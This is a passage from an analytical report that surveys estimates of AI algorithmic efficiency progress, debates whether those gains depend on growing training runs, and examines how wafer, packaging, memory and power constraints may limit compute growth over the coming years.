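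Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) measured that running cost in *The Price of Progress* by combining benchmark results with token prices from April 2024 to November 2025. They found that the price of a given score fell five- to tenfold a year among the best-value models. To isolate software progress, they looked only at open-weight models, which sell at thin margins because any company can host them, and divided out the falling price of hardware. The remaining decline was 3.2-fold a year on GPQA (90% interval 1.5 to 6.8) and 3.3-fold on AIME (1.4 to 7.9). When they included every open model instead of only the best-value ones, the GPQA figure dropped to 0.85, which would mean no progress, though the interval extended up to 1.7. The cost of running whichever model scored highest rose between three- and eighteenfold a year. A company planning to run thousands of AI researchers would be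 paying for models near the top, so it can't count on the threefold saving.

Two further figures are informed guesses. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, put the current rate at "maybe ~4x/year" in a 2025 passage that Steven Byrnes quotes in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. Amodei's team had estimated 1.68-fold in 2020. He gave no data, but he can see internal test results that outsiders can't. The tenfold guess in the Epoch AI newsletter essay comes from Anson Ho, the first author of both papers above. It is higher than his published central estimates partly because it covers post-training. In a simpler comparison that Ho also cites, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used the same amount of training compute as GPT-3 but did far better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. A comparison across OpenAI's models implies two- to fivefold a year.

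| Source | Data | What it covers | Fall per year | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Over 200 evaluations, 2012–2023 | Pretraining, text prediction | about 3× | 1.5–64× (90%) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 179 models, 38 benchmarks | Mostly pretraining, frontier models | about 6× | 1–50× across model families |
| MIRI, 2025 | Models from 2023–2025 | Catch-up, including post-training gains | 16–60× | 2–200× (80%, around a guess of 20×) |
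| Gundlach and colleagues, 2025 | Prices, April 2024 to November 2025 | Running models, not training them | about 3× | 1.5–6.8× on GPQA (90%) |
| Amodei, 2025 | Judgement | Algorithms and efficient use of hardware | about 4× | none given |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | Judgement from earlier estimates | All training | about 10× | 2–50× (80%) |

Papers from the second half of 2026 still rely on these numbers. *The Closing Window* (2026), from August, cites a range of three- to sixtyfold. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), from October, pools older estimates, including one for image recognition, where the compute needed halved every nine months. It treats the similar rates for pretraining and for running models as a sign that the two kinds of measurement agree. This is weak evidence, because a developer can reduce the compute needed to run a model by using more to train it.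 The data behind all these estimates end in 2025, so they are little help in measuring any speed-up from AI systems that now do part of the research.

### Biases in the data

In the 2024 equation, software quality depends only on the date, as if every developer had equally good methods in a given year. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, explains that this can bias the result in either direction. If the developers with the best methods also use the most data, the regression attributes part of their advantage to data and underestimates software progress. It overestimates progress if developers with worse methods use more data to compensate, because the extra data then seems to achieve little. In simulations where true progress was 45% a year, the estimate was 16.5% when the correlation between data and method quality was 0.5, and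 93% when it was −0.5.

Whitfill found a hint that the 2024 estimate is too high. In controlled experiments, loss fell with the amount of data at an exponent of about 0.37, while the historical fit had an exponent of about 0.04. If selection explained the whole discrepancy, the estimated exponential growth rate would be about nine times too high, and progress of threefold a year would shrink to the ninth root of three, or about 1.13-fold.

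That would severely undermine the efficiency premise, but the evidence for such a large correction is thin. Whitfill calls it a first pass because the experiments and the historical data differ in many other ways, and the 2024 paper attributes the discrepancy to the scale of the models in its dataset. In later work with two colleagues, listed by Epoch AI, Whitfill estimated threefold a year, with an interval from twofold to fortyfold.

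He is right that developers differ. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) studied 809 models in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* and found that the most efficient developer got about 61 times as much out of its compute as small developers did. Even within one company, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th. The Rosetta Stone approach avoids much of this problem by estimating k from models with the same recipe, but that estimate is based on only 12 Llama models.

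Another critic argued that Scher's result was driven by Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, whose developers had made up for inefficient methods with enormous amounts of compute. Scher acknowledged a case of this problem, which the invented example above illustrates. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet about a week after Grok 3, in the same capability band and with far less estimated compute, but no one had found a way to cut compute by an order of magnitude in that week. When Scher reran the analysis without both models, however, the median stayed at 16-fold and the weighted average fell only from 57-fold to 44-fold. The critic withdrew the claim that these models drove the result, though he still thought the method unreliable because its answers varied so widely.

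The remaining disagreement between Scher and the critic was small. Each forecast how much training compute a developer would need in September 2026 to match a DeepSeek model from a year earlier. Scher's central forecast was a twentieth of the compute used to train the original model, and the critic's was about a thirteenth. The critic added that this measure would overstate real catch-up progress, partly because newer models are more likely to have had training aimed at the benchmarks.

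Training that targets benchmarks raises scores more than general ability, and its effect is hard to correct for. Mertens and colleagues found signs of this when they repeated their analysis on a mathematics benchmark. Their estimate of the progress common to all developers over the study period rose from 7.5-fold to 11-fold, and the estimated efficiency gap between models at the 90th and 10th percentiles rose from 41-fold to 186-fold. Epoch AI's Ho thinks accounting for such training should lower the estimates only slightly, because models do generalise to some extent. That correction may be too small for AI research, since choosing a worthwhile experiment has little in common with answering exam questions.

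Missing data on post-training can bias the estimates up or down. The 2024 paper leaves out post-training, so it misses the benefit of reasoning training. In one estimate that Epoch AI lists, that benefit is roughly tenfold on GPQA and MATH. Scher's scores include the benefit, but his compute figures mostly leave out the compute used to get it. He judged that post-training took under a tenth of pretraining compute for the vast majority of his models, though some, such as Grok 4, used a lot. As companies use more compute for reinforcement learning, leaving it out will make new models look more efficient than they are. Estimates based on training compute also leave out the compute that reasoning models use for each answer.

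### Are the gains really new algorithms?

Setting aside the Transformer itself and the correction to the balance between parameters and data, Byrnes attributes most of the measured improvement to better data, distillation, support for longer contexts, and engineering that makes fuller use of chips. He estimates that better architectures, optimizers and similar changes have contributed less than a tenfold improvement since 2018, or about 30% a year. He also thinks the 2024 estimate counts the Transformer's growing advantage in larger runs as new progress, even though it comes from a single invention.

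Byrnes objected to Amodei's figure because of double counting. Suppose a company uses 60% of its chips' theoretical speed, buys more chips, and drops to 40% because the larger cluster is harder to coordinate. Its engineers then restore it to 60%. The company might record this as a 1.5-fold gain from better software, but anyone who counted the new chips at 60% efficiency has already included that gain. Published utilisation figures for large training runs, collected by a commenter on the essay, have stayed between about 30% and 55% since 2019, so this kind of work has mostly kept pace with larger clusters. Byrnes also noted that fourfold a year over seven years would compound to about 16,000-fold, which he found unbelievable. Another commenter replied that Amodei had been describing the rate in 2025, not the average since 2018.

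Byrnes tested his account on nanochat, a small open project that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Training it costs about $73, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 seven years earlier, a 600-fold fall. He attributes roughly sixfold to cheaper hardware, eightfold to better data, fivefold to learning algorithms and 2.5-fold to engineering. Excluding hardware leaves a hundredfold fall, or about 1.9-fold a year. The breakdown is a guess made to show that his account could fit, and GPT-2 is a very low standard of capability, but the total comes from an actual training run.

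Several commenters thought Byrnes's definition of an algorithm was too narrow. One listed more than a dozen techniques in recent DeepSeek and Kimi models that the study behind his count had not tested. Another argued that reinforcement learning should count as an efficiency gain because it lets a small model match a much larger one trained without it. This commenter added that the training problems would be useless without the algorithm. Byrnes had listed reinforcement learning as important, but as a kind of progress that is hard to express as a compute multiplier.

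Whether better data is called algorithmic progress matters little for the efficiency premise, since it lowers the compute that a research-capable system needs just as a new algorithm would. Byrnes's argument matters more for gains that a frontier developer short of chips wouldn't get. Hardware utilisation counts as part of chip supply, distillation needs a stronger model to learn from, and an advantage that grows only with the size of the training run will stop growing once runs stop getting larger.

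### Frontier progress and catch-up progress

Catch-up progress is easy to observe because both the original model and the later one that matches it with less compute exist. Frontier progress is how much more capable the best model becomes, for a given amount of compute, because of better software. Measuring it directly would require training a model with old methods and today's compute, which nobody does because of the expense.

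The two rates can differ widely. The 809-model study by Mertens and colleagues covers late 2022 to early 2025. Among the smallest models from major developers that reached a modest score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the compute required fell fiftyfold. With smaller developers included, it fell almost 8,000-fold. Progress shared by the whole field was only 7.5-fold between the first and last periods of the study, or roughly 3.5-fold a year, and the regression places all of that shared gain before mid-2024.

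Among frontier models, the score rose from 30% for Llama 2 70B to 85% for GPT-4.5, while estimated training compute grew about 5,000-fold. In the paper's breakdown, extra compute accounts for more than the entire improvement. Better methods also helped, but GPT-4.5 was so inefficient by OpenAI's own standards that this more than cancelled their contribution.

The choice of GPT-4.5 as the final model weakens this result, because an inefficient final model makes software progress look smaller than it was, whereas an inefficient early model exaggerates it in the line method. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5 by putting more post-training into a smaller model, and GPT-5 is well ahead on the Rosetta Stone scale. Mertens and colleagues also left out reasoning models, and they report that frontier progress depends less on scale when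 the few in their data are included. Their compute figure for GPT-4.5, about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, is an outside estimate and looks high. If the true figure were a tenth of that, their equation would attribute about 85% of the improvement to compute, so their broad conclusion would still hold for models without reasoning training.

In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used about 7,000 model checkpoints from 2022 to 2026 to estimate the best scores that models typically reach at each level of pretraining compute. On four of six benchmarks, the limits fitted to earlier models still described later ones well, but in mathematical reasoning the limit kept rising. If the compute needed had fallen tenfold a year for every capability, the limits should have risen on all six. Post-training has probably brought large gains in areas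 where programs can check the answers and much smaller gains elsewhere.

The frontier rate applies to the first system capable of mostly autonomous research, because no stronger model exists to copy. The evidence best supports a rate of three- to sixfold a year, or about 0.5 to 0.8 orders of magnitude. Ho's tenfold is possible if post-training has sped progress up, and a much lower rate is possible if Whitfill's bias is large. By comparison, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the training compute of the largest models grows about fivefold a year, or 0.7 orders of magnitude. If the threshold were four orders of magnitude away and compute stopped growing, software progress alone would take about eight years to reach it at threefold a year and five at sixfold. The sixtyfold catch-up rate, which doesn't apply here, would give a little over two years.

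Catch-up progress determines how soon others can follow. A rival with a tenth of the leader's compute could reproduce the first research-capable system after about two years if the compute needed fell threefold a year, or after about nine months if it fell twentyfold. According to *The Closing Window*, governments that try to control dangerous AI by monitoring large computing clusters would have to keep lowering the amount of compute that triggers oversight, and eventually a developer could train a dangerous model on a cluster too small for them to notice.

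## Do efficiency gains depend on larger training runs?

The yearly efficiency gains in the last section were measured while training runs were growing quickly. If part of those gains appeared only because the runs got bigger, software progress will slow when growth in chip supply slows, and forecasts that treat the two as independent will overestimate the pace of progress.

### Parallel curves and steeper curves

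Above the floor that no amount of compute removes, loss falls roughly as a power of compute: A × C^(−a) for an old method, say, and B × C^(−b) for a new one. When a run uses the new method with compute C, the multiplier is

multiplier = (A/B)^(1/a) × C^(b/a − 1)

If the exponents a and b are equal, C drops out, so the multiplier is the same at every scale and the two loss curves are parallel lines on logarithmic axes. If b is larger than a, the new method's line is steeper and the gap widens as compute grows. *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) fits such curves to ordinary language models and to diffusion models, which fill in many tokens at once, and compares the exponents and the constant gaps separately.

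Two hypothetical training methods are each three times as efficient as the old one in a run of 10¹⁸ FLOP. The first produces a parallel shift, so it is still three times as efficient at 10²⁷ FLOP. The second raises the exponent from 0.06 to 0.08, so its multiplier grows with the cube root of compute and reaches 3,000 at 10²⁷ FLOP. If a developer adopts the second method, discovers nothing else, and increases the compute in its training runs fivefold a year, its efficiency relative to the old method improves 1.7-fold a year. An analyst would take that for steady software progress, but the improvement stops when the runs stop growing, even if the researchers work exactly as before.

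An appendix to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives an extreme version, in which capability equals min(A, T) × T. Here A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If T stays fixed, better algorithms raise capability only until A reaches T, when capability levels off at T².

### The MIT experiments

The main evidence that real methods behave like the steeper curve comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025). The 2024 estimate of nearly threefold progress a year implies that language models became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. The known inventions seemed to add up to far less, and the study set out to explain the gap.

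The researchers first took a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, swapped one modern component at a time for an older one, and measured how much more compute the altered model needed to reach the same loss. The largest gain, 1.87-fold, came from a better normalization method, which rescales the signals inside the network. AdamW gave a 1.67-fold gain over an older optimizer, a newer way of encoding word positions gave 1.44-fold, and a newer activation function gave 1.17-fold. Changing the learning-rate schedule made less than a 5% difference.

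Multiplying these separate gains overstated the total improvement. From the LSTM, the type of network that the Transformer replaced, to a modern Transformer, the predicted improvement was 21.7-fold and the measured one was 7.9-fold. For four components added to the Transformer since 2017, the prediction was 3.55-fold and the measurement was 1.33-fold. Swapping out one part exaggerates what it contributed, because the replacement does not fit the parts around it. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it would run worse than it did in a Model T.

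Including published estimates for mixture of experts, better datasets and better tokenizers (which split text into tokens) raised the total to about 76-fold. That still left a gap of nearly 300-fold.

To find out whether scale explained the gap, they trained LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million parameters and Transformers with 1.6 to 29 million, all on the same web text. Some Transformers were modern, and others were "retro" models with the four newer components removed. They tuned the learning rate for each family and fitted curves to the best runs from 10¹⁶ FLOP upwards.

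The modern and retro Transformers had almost the same exponent, 0.093 and 0.089, while the LSTM's was 0.067. To reach a loss 3.4 above the floor, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern Transformer, and to reach 2.5 above it, 29 times as much. Extrapolating the curves to 2017 training budgets gives a gap of about 77 times. The switch from the LSTM to the Transformer therefore changed the exponent much more than years of later refinements did.

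A second scale-dependent gain comes from correcting the balance between parameters and data. It was calculated from published scaling laws, without training any models. In large runs, the gain grows with the training budget, although the exponent of the underlying scaling law stays the same.

At the 2023 budget of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the switch to the Transformer increases efficiency 352-fold, the rebalancing 3.7-fold, and everything else they counted 2.6-fold, or about 3,360-fold in total. Because these gains multiply, they compared them on a logarithmic scale, where the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the total. The 91% in the first section is for the larger budgets of 2025. They suggest that at 10¹⁶ FLOP, a decade of algorithmic progress could amount to only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold they attribute to Moore's law over ten years.

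Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses figures from an earlier version of the study to estimate the efficiency gain if training runs had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP from 2017 to 2025. The total gain falls from 21,400-fold to 155-fold, and efficiency doubles about every 13 months instead of about every 7. Most of the 155-fold gain comes from the Transformer, which already improved efficiency about 28-fold at 10¹⁷ FLOP. Dividing out the Transformer's share leaves less than sixfold over eight years, or about 1.2-fold a year, for everything else in the study. A developer facing a chip shortage already has the Transformer, so the 1.2-fold rate is more relevant for this kind of progress.

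The choice of baseline can also make progress appear or disappear. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of mixture-of-experts models, each trained with more compute than the last. The models' efficiency rises by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs but stays at twice that of dense Transformers, which implies no progress over time. The gain from the rebalancing also depends on the baseline. The paper's formula puts it at nearly 400-fold for a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, but only relative to old advice that developers stopped following years ago. A forecaster who kept that baseline would count a correction from 2022 as new progress every year.

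### How far to trust the extrapolation

The largest LSTM runs used roughly 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the 2023 figures extend their curve by about five orders of magnitude. A frontier run today uses about five orders of magnitude more compute than those figures assume. Anson Ho, in Epoch AI's newsletter, calls the extrapolation heroic and points out that scale-dependence might itself change with scale. In the paper's own sensitivity test, the total gain ranges from 485-fold to about 36,000-fold when the difference between two exponents is made 25% larger or smaller and the curves still match the losses measured at 10¹⁶ FLOP. But the same two changes account for most of the gain in every case.

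There are other reasons to distrust exponents from such small models. Researchers later traced OpenAI's mistaken 2020 advice partly to the small size of the models behind it. Researchers have also spent years learning how to scale Transformers and put very little work into scaling LSTMs, so better tuning might make the LSTM's curve steeper and shrink the Transformer's advantage. But the models processed only 128 tokens at a time, which probably understated the Transformer's advantage, because the LSTM's difficulty retaining information from distant text hardly matters over so short a stretch.

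The nearer part of the extrapolation agrees with other work. Its 77-fold gap for 2017 is close to the 60-fold gap in the 2024 study by Ho and colleagues. An earlier study of speech models also found that Transformers improve faster with scale than LSTMs. However, some comparisons of other architectures and optimizers found little difference in scaling exponents. So the Transformer's dependence on scale is well supported, but it may be unusual among architectures and optimizers.

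Mixture of experts also seems to give larger efficiency gains at larger scales. Gundlach and colleagues assumed a constant twofold gain from this design, based on published comparisons. Larger tests by Tian and colleagues found a gain of about sevenfold at 10²² FLOP, which was still rising with compute. Forethought cites another paper that puts the gain at twentyfold at 10²⁰ FLOP. The two papers' estimates differ, but the gain grows with scale in both, so Gundlach and colleagues' figures probably understate how much architectural progress has depended on larger training runs.

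The study's most serious omissions are data and post-training. It measures loss on one fixed dataset, so it can't measure the gains from better data, and it covers inventions only up to 2023, before developers relied heavily on reasoning training. The 88% is therefore a share of only the gains the study counted, which exclude the areas where companies have lately made much of their progress.

### Compute-dependent and compute-independent advances

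Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, had already sorted inventions by whether they need scale. Compute-independent advances help about equally at low and high compute, while compute-dependent ones help a great deal at high compute but have little effect, or even hurt, at low compute. From published results, they estimated compute-dependent gains of 20- to 50-fold for the Transformer, 7- to 11-fold for mixture of experts and about 5- to 7-fold for sparse attention, which skips some comparisons between tokens. They estimated compute-independent gains of only about 1.7-fold each for rotary position encoding and layer normalization.

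The compute-dependent advances make up 86% to 89% of that list on a logarithmic scale, very close to the MIT result. The Transformer dominates both lists, so the agreement is less impressive than it looks.

They then tested several of these changes on small GPT-2-style models of two sizes. A number below one means the change made training less efficient.

| Change | How the paper classifies it | Multiplier at about 50 million parameters | Multiplier at about 110 million parameters |
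|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Layer normalization | Independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position encoding | Independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Layer normalization, rotary encoding and FlashAttention together | Independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |

Sanderson and colleagues read these results as support for their classification. The two compute-dependent changes did improve with model size, but neither reached a multiplier of one, so neither helped at any size tested. The supposedly compute-independent gains shrank, which is harder to reconcile with the classification. The combined multiplier fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size, and if that continued, little of the gain would remain in frontier models.

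The decline may partly come from the set-up. Every run stopped after 50,000 steps, but a full-size model of this kind needs about 600,000 to converge, so the test favours methods that learn quickly at the start. The larger model's entry for sparse attention also looks wrong, because sparse attention ended with a clearly lower loss than the baseline, which by the paper's definition should give a multiplier of at least one. Two model sizes so close together also can't establish a trend with scale. The classification is useful, but the evidence for it comes mainly from the published results.

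The compute-dependent label covers gains in running models as well as in training them. Multi-query attention had almost no effect on training efficiency when researchers introduced it, but it made one stage of text generation about twelve times as fast. It counts as compute-dependent because memory matters more in large models. It helps a company short of chips run AI researchers with less compute, but it doesn't reduce the compute needed to train them.

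### DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1

Sanderson and colleagues' main example from the industry is DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024. Its training took 2.788 million GPU-hours on H800s, a version of NVIDIA's H100 made to comply with American export rules. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which performed about as well or slightly worse, took about 11 times as many, or 30.84 million GPU-hours on H100s, according to the table in Microsoft Azure's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B*.

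Chip hours can mislead when the chips differ, but counting operations gives nearly the same result. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3 has 37 billion active parameters and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. At six operations per active parameter per token, that comes to 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Notebookcheck, a technology site, reports 3.8 × 10²⁵ for the Llama model, or 11.6 times as much. The two companies therefore performed a similar number of operations per chip hour, and DeepSeek used fewer chip hours because its training run required fewer operations. Almost all of the reduction comes from using 37 billion parameters per token instead of 405 billion, since the two models trained on similar amounts of text.

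This doesn't mean that methods improved elevenfold between the two models. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) explains that Meta chose a standard dense Transformer over mixture of experts to keep training stable, so the comparison starts from a design that was already less efficient than the best available. DeepSeek also had help from distilling its R1 reasoning model, as the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes. The chip hours don't include the experiments behind the final run, and nobody outside the companies can tell how much of the difference came from better data.

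People who think software can make up for missing chips can still point to the result, since a developer with restricted access to hardware nearly matched frontier models with about a tenth of the compute. Sanderson and colleagues conclude that better methods could keep raising capability even if compute stopped growing.

The case also supports the opposite view, that efficiency gains depend on large training runs. The saving came mostly from mixture of experts, whose advantage grows with the size of the run, and a run of 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP is still very large. A developer limited to 10²⁰ FLOP would gain much less from copying the whole design. DeepSeek's chief executive said in 2024 that money had never been a problem for the company, but that bans on advanced chips were a problem.

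The right reading depends on how many chips the developer has when the shortage begins. A company whose largest run stays at 10²⁷ FLOP keeps every multiplier its methods have at that scale and can adopt any other method that works there. It loses only the further growth in those multipliers that larger runs would bring. DeepSeek-V3 is good evidence that a developer with a large but limited stock of chips can get a big gain that others have left unused, but it is little help in estimating how many such gains remain, especially for a frontier company that already uses sparse models.

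### What can still improve at constant compute?

The past record may be a weaker guide to what would happen in a chip shortage than it seems. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that researchers found scale-dependent methods because compute was growing, and that they would look for different ones if that growth stopped. Academic laboratories already work on getting more out of small runs. This argument about incentives is plausible, but nobody has shown that the alternative methods exist.

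Better evidence comes from an experiment that held compute constant and varied the methods. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) took one published model recipe and one public text collection from each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained models with different combinations of recipe and data, using budgets from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, six years of better data raised training efficiency 12-fold, and six years of better model recipes raised it 3.7-fold.

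Replacing both the old data and the old recipe with new ones improved efficiency 1.57-fold a year. Software progress therefore continued at a fixed scale, but much more slowly than the threefold a year usually quoted. Over the six years, it compounds to 15-fold, about a third of the 44-fold that comes from multiplying the separate gains from data and recipe. Patel and Han describe these gains as mostly independent because adding the two effects explains 88% of the variation in scores. Measured in compute saved, though, the gains overlap a lot, much as the components did in the MIT experiments.

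These numbers could be higher or lower for large models. Patel and Han suspect that careful filtering helps small models most, because they have little capacity to waste on bad text. Forethought cites a paper which claims that filtering helps less as compute grows, until no filtering works best. Many improvements to model recipes are meant to keep very large runs from breaking down, so a test at 10¹⁹ FLOP misses much of their value. Most of the collections were also selected from the same archive of web pages, and developers can't keep improving their selection from a fixed archive forever.

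Developers can make more post-training data, however, including reinforcement-learning environments (practice tasks with automatic graders). Ho argues that better environments might raise capability substantially without larger pretraining runs. The rising limit that Zhang and colleagues found in mathematical reasoning is some evidence for this. But their measure excludes post-training compute, so some of the rise may come from larger reinforcement-learning runs.

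Reinforcement learning probably depends on scale as well, because a model that never succeeds has nothing to learn from. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Millidge, 2025) attributes part of the recent success of reinforcement learning to base models finally becoming good enough to earn some reward. Forethought reports that small models plateau well below large ones, but finds no conclusive measurements of how the benefit changes with compute. But a developer at today's frontier already has base models that good, and could keep improving its tasks and graders on the same chips.

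Undiscovered methods are harder to assess. Ho thinks large improvements at constant compute are probably hard to find, since researchers would otherwise have found them, but he doesn't rule out that a great many capable AI researchers would succeed. Forethought's essay adds a reason for optimism. If each increase in compute makes a new set of methods worthwhile, researchers at 10²⁷ FLOP may have barely begun to explore the methods that work at that scale, and the slow progress at 10¹⁸ FLOP would be a poor guide to what they'll find.

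Large runs also make such methods easier to notice. At today's scale, even a badly built Transformer would beat an LSTM by a wide margin, but a small early test might have missed the difference. In Epoch AI's newsletter, Henry Josephson, one of Sanderson's co-authors, reports an objection from the researcher Tom Davidson, who argued that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments and that progress hadn't slowed even though fewer and fewer runs were at the frontier. Josephson replied that a "small" experiment at a leading company may now use hundreds of H100s, enough to reveal many scale-dependent gains.

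Data and post-training lower the share of progress that depends on growing compute. If they contributed another 12-fold and 10-fold on top of the 3,360-fold gain in the MIT study, and neither gain depended on scale, the scale-dependent share would fall from 88% to about 56%. In Forethought's calculation, holding compute constant roughly doubles the doubling time, which also removes about half the rate of progress. If the rate does halve, the three- to sixfold yearly progress at the frontier would drop to between 1.7- and 2.4-fold with no growth in compute. A chip shortage would more likely slow compute growth than stop it, and progress would then fall between those rates and the present ones.

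## When will chip supply slow the growth of training compute?

Software progress might lose about half its speed if compute stopped growing. Current projections have the compute used in the largest training runs growing about fourfold a year until 2028 or 2029, then between 1.4- and 2.2-fold a year. Chipmakers already can't fill all their orders, but the leading AI companies can outbid the makers of phones and PCs. So far, these companies have faced high prices and long waits, but their compute is still growing fast.

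### Wafers and packaging

AI chips are made on silicon wafers, discs on which a chip factory, or fab, prints the circuits. Forecasters used to think there were plenty of wafers. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, estimated that the Taiwanese company TSMC had about 90% of the market and that AI chips had used at most 3% of its two most advanced production lines in 2023. Even if output doubled every year, AI chips would need no more than about 40% of those lines by 2027, so Dean thought wafers were very unlikely to hold AI back before 2028.

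The slack disappeared sooner than that. Chen (2026), in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*, reported in September that TSMC's two newest generations of chipmaking were in short supply. AI companies also have less capacity left to take from other buyers, because high-performance computing, the category that includes AI chips, already brought in 68% of TSMC's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and smartphones only 21%. 박 (2026), in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"*, reported that TSMC expects supply to be even tighter in 2027.

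TSMC is expanding as fast as it can. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026) puts the company's capital spending for 2026 at $60–64 billion. Chief executive C.C. Wei said on the October earnings call that nearly 20 fabs were under construction (张, 2026, *台积电法说会*, a Chinese transcript of the call). He expects capacity for 2-nanometre chips, the newest generation, to more than double in 2027. New fabs for 3-nanometre chips should start production in Taiwan in the first half of 2027, in Arizona in the third quarter of 2027, and at a second Taiwanese site and in Japan in 2028.

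According to SemiWiki, Wei has also said that a fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two to reach full output. A fab that TSMC approves at the end of 2026 would therefore reach full output between the end of 2029 and the end of 2031. TSMC's total capacity has historically grown by less than 10% a year, so AI chip production could multiply only by taking over lines that served other products. TSMC is still converting older equipment to make 3-nanometre chips, but it can convert each machine only once.

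New chipmaking machines are scarce too. ASML, the leading supplier, says its order book for 2028 is well filled, and some customers already want to order for 2029 and 2030, according to onvista's *TSMC trotz Rekordgewinn mit verhaltenem Ausblick* (2026).

After printing the circuits, manufacturers must join the processor to its memory. TSMC's method, CoWoS, mounts both on a shared layer of silicon so that data can move between them quickly. CoWoS was the main limit on AI chip production in 2023, when TSMC could process about 14,000 to 15,000 wafers a month this way. Capacity has since grown about sevenfold. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* cites industry estimates of 106,000 wafers a month in 2026 and a target of 227,000 in 2027.

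The research firm DIGITIMES expects customers to need about 180,000 a month in 2027, according to 聯合新聞網's *2027年先進封裝晶片由台積電主導*. If the capacity estimates are for the end of each year and TSMC expands steadily between them, its capacity will average about 167,000 a month in 2027. Packaging would stay tight for much of the year and ease towards the end. That easing could easily come later, because newer chips take several times longer to test and packaging equipment now takes up to eight months to arrive. But eight months is short compared with the time needed to build a fab, so packaging is unlikely to be the limit for the rest of the decade.

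### Memory

High-bandwidth memory is probably the scarcest part now. It is made of stacked DRAM chips, the working memory that phones and PCs also use, and without enough of it a fast processor has to wait for data. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make about 90% of the world's DRAM, and all three expect the shortage to last.

Samsung has sold its entire 2027 output of HBM4, the current generation. It expects the memory shortage to get worse in 2027 and continue in 2028, according to CNews' *Тотальный дефицит памяти продолжится не менее двух лет* (2026). SK Hynix expects demand to exceed supply through 2030. In a results statement quoted in TechRadar's *'Supply shortage to persist through 2030'* (2026), it attributes the shortage to the difficulty of the newest processes and the time it takes to build plants. Micron's chief executive expects supply to be "much tighter in calendar 2027 and 2028"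 than in 2026, as Engadget's *There is no end in sight for the GPU supply problem* reports.

Samsung's head of memory sales, Jaejoong Kim, told investors that the next generations of high-bandwidth memory will take more factory capacity to make because their dies will be larger and have more metal layers. New plants will be slow to add supply. SK Hynix is spending at least 40 trillion won ($30 billion) on capacity this year, up from about 30 trillion in 2025, but one of its new plants, costing $13 billion, isn't due to open until 2030, according to Root.cz's *Nedostatek pamětí může trvat až do roku 2030, říká výrobce SK Hynix* (2026).

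Memory makers have been switching production from ordinary DRAM to high-bandwidth memory. A Samsung executive said high-bandwidth memory could rise from 20% of DRAM output in 2026 to nearly 30% in 2027, and others expect almost 40% by 2029. If total DRAM output stayed constant, this shift would raise the supply of high-bandwidth memory by about half in 2027 but by only about 15% a year over the next two years. Faster growth after 2027 would require new plants, better yields or designs that get more memory from each wafer.

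Memory makers profit from high prices, so they have an interest in predicting a long shortage. The long-term agreements their customers have signed are better evidence of how long it will last. SK Hynix has such agreements for more than half of its 2027 and 2028 capacity (Ganglani, 2026, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*). Samsung's agreements, with ten large customers, cover 60–70% of its capacity. JP Morgan expects DRAM prices at the end of 2026 to be 400% higher than in 2024. Investors are less convinced that the shortage will last. When SK Hynix announced record profits in October, its shares were down by about half from their mid-year peak because shareholders feared a slowdown in AI spending. Falling demand would end the shortage much sooner than new plants could.

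### Data centres and power

In 2024 Epoch AI studied whether training runs could keep growing fourfold a year until 2030, when they would reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Epoch judged this likely to be feasible and expected power to limit growth before chips did.

The power calculation starts from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took 27 megawatts to train. The 2030 run would do about 5,000 times as much arithmetic. Epoch expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient, 8-bit arithmetic to double that, and training to last three times as long. Together these cut the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would draw about 200 times as much power as Llama's, or nearly 6 gigawatts. At the time, all the data centres in the United States drew a little over 20 gigawatts on average.

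Money alone can't expand the electricity grid quickly. New transmission lines typically take about ten years, generators recently waited an average of five years for a grid connection, and a large transformer can take two years to arrive. But AI companies can afford to build their own power stations, because chips cost much more than electricity. Epoch calculated that building gas plants and buying the fuel would add only about 20% to the cost of the hardware, or about 40% by 2030.

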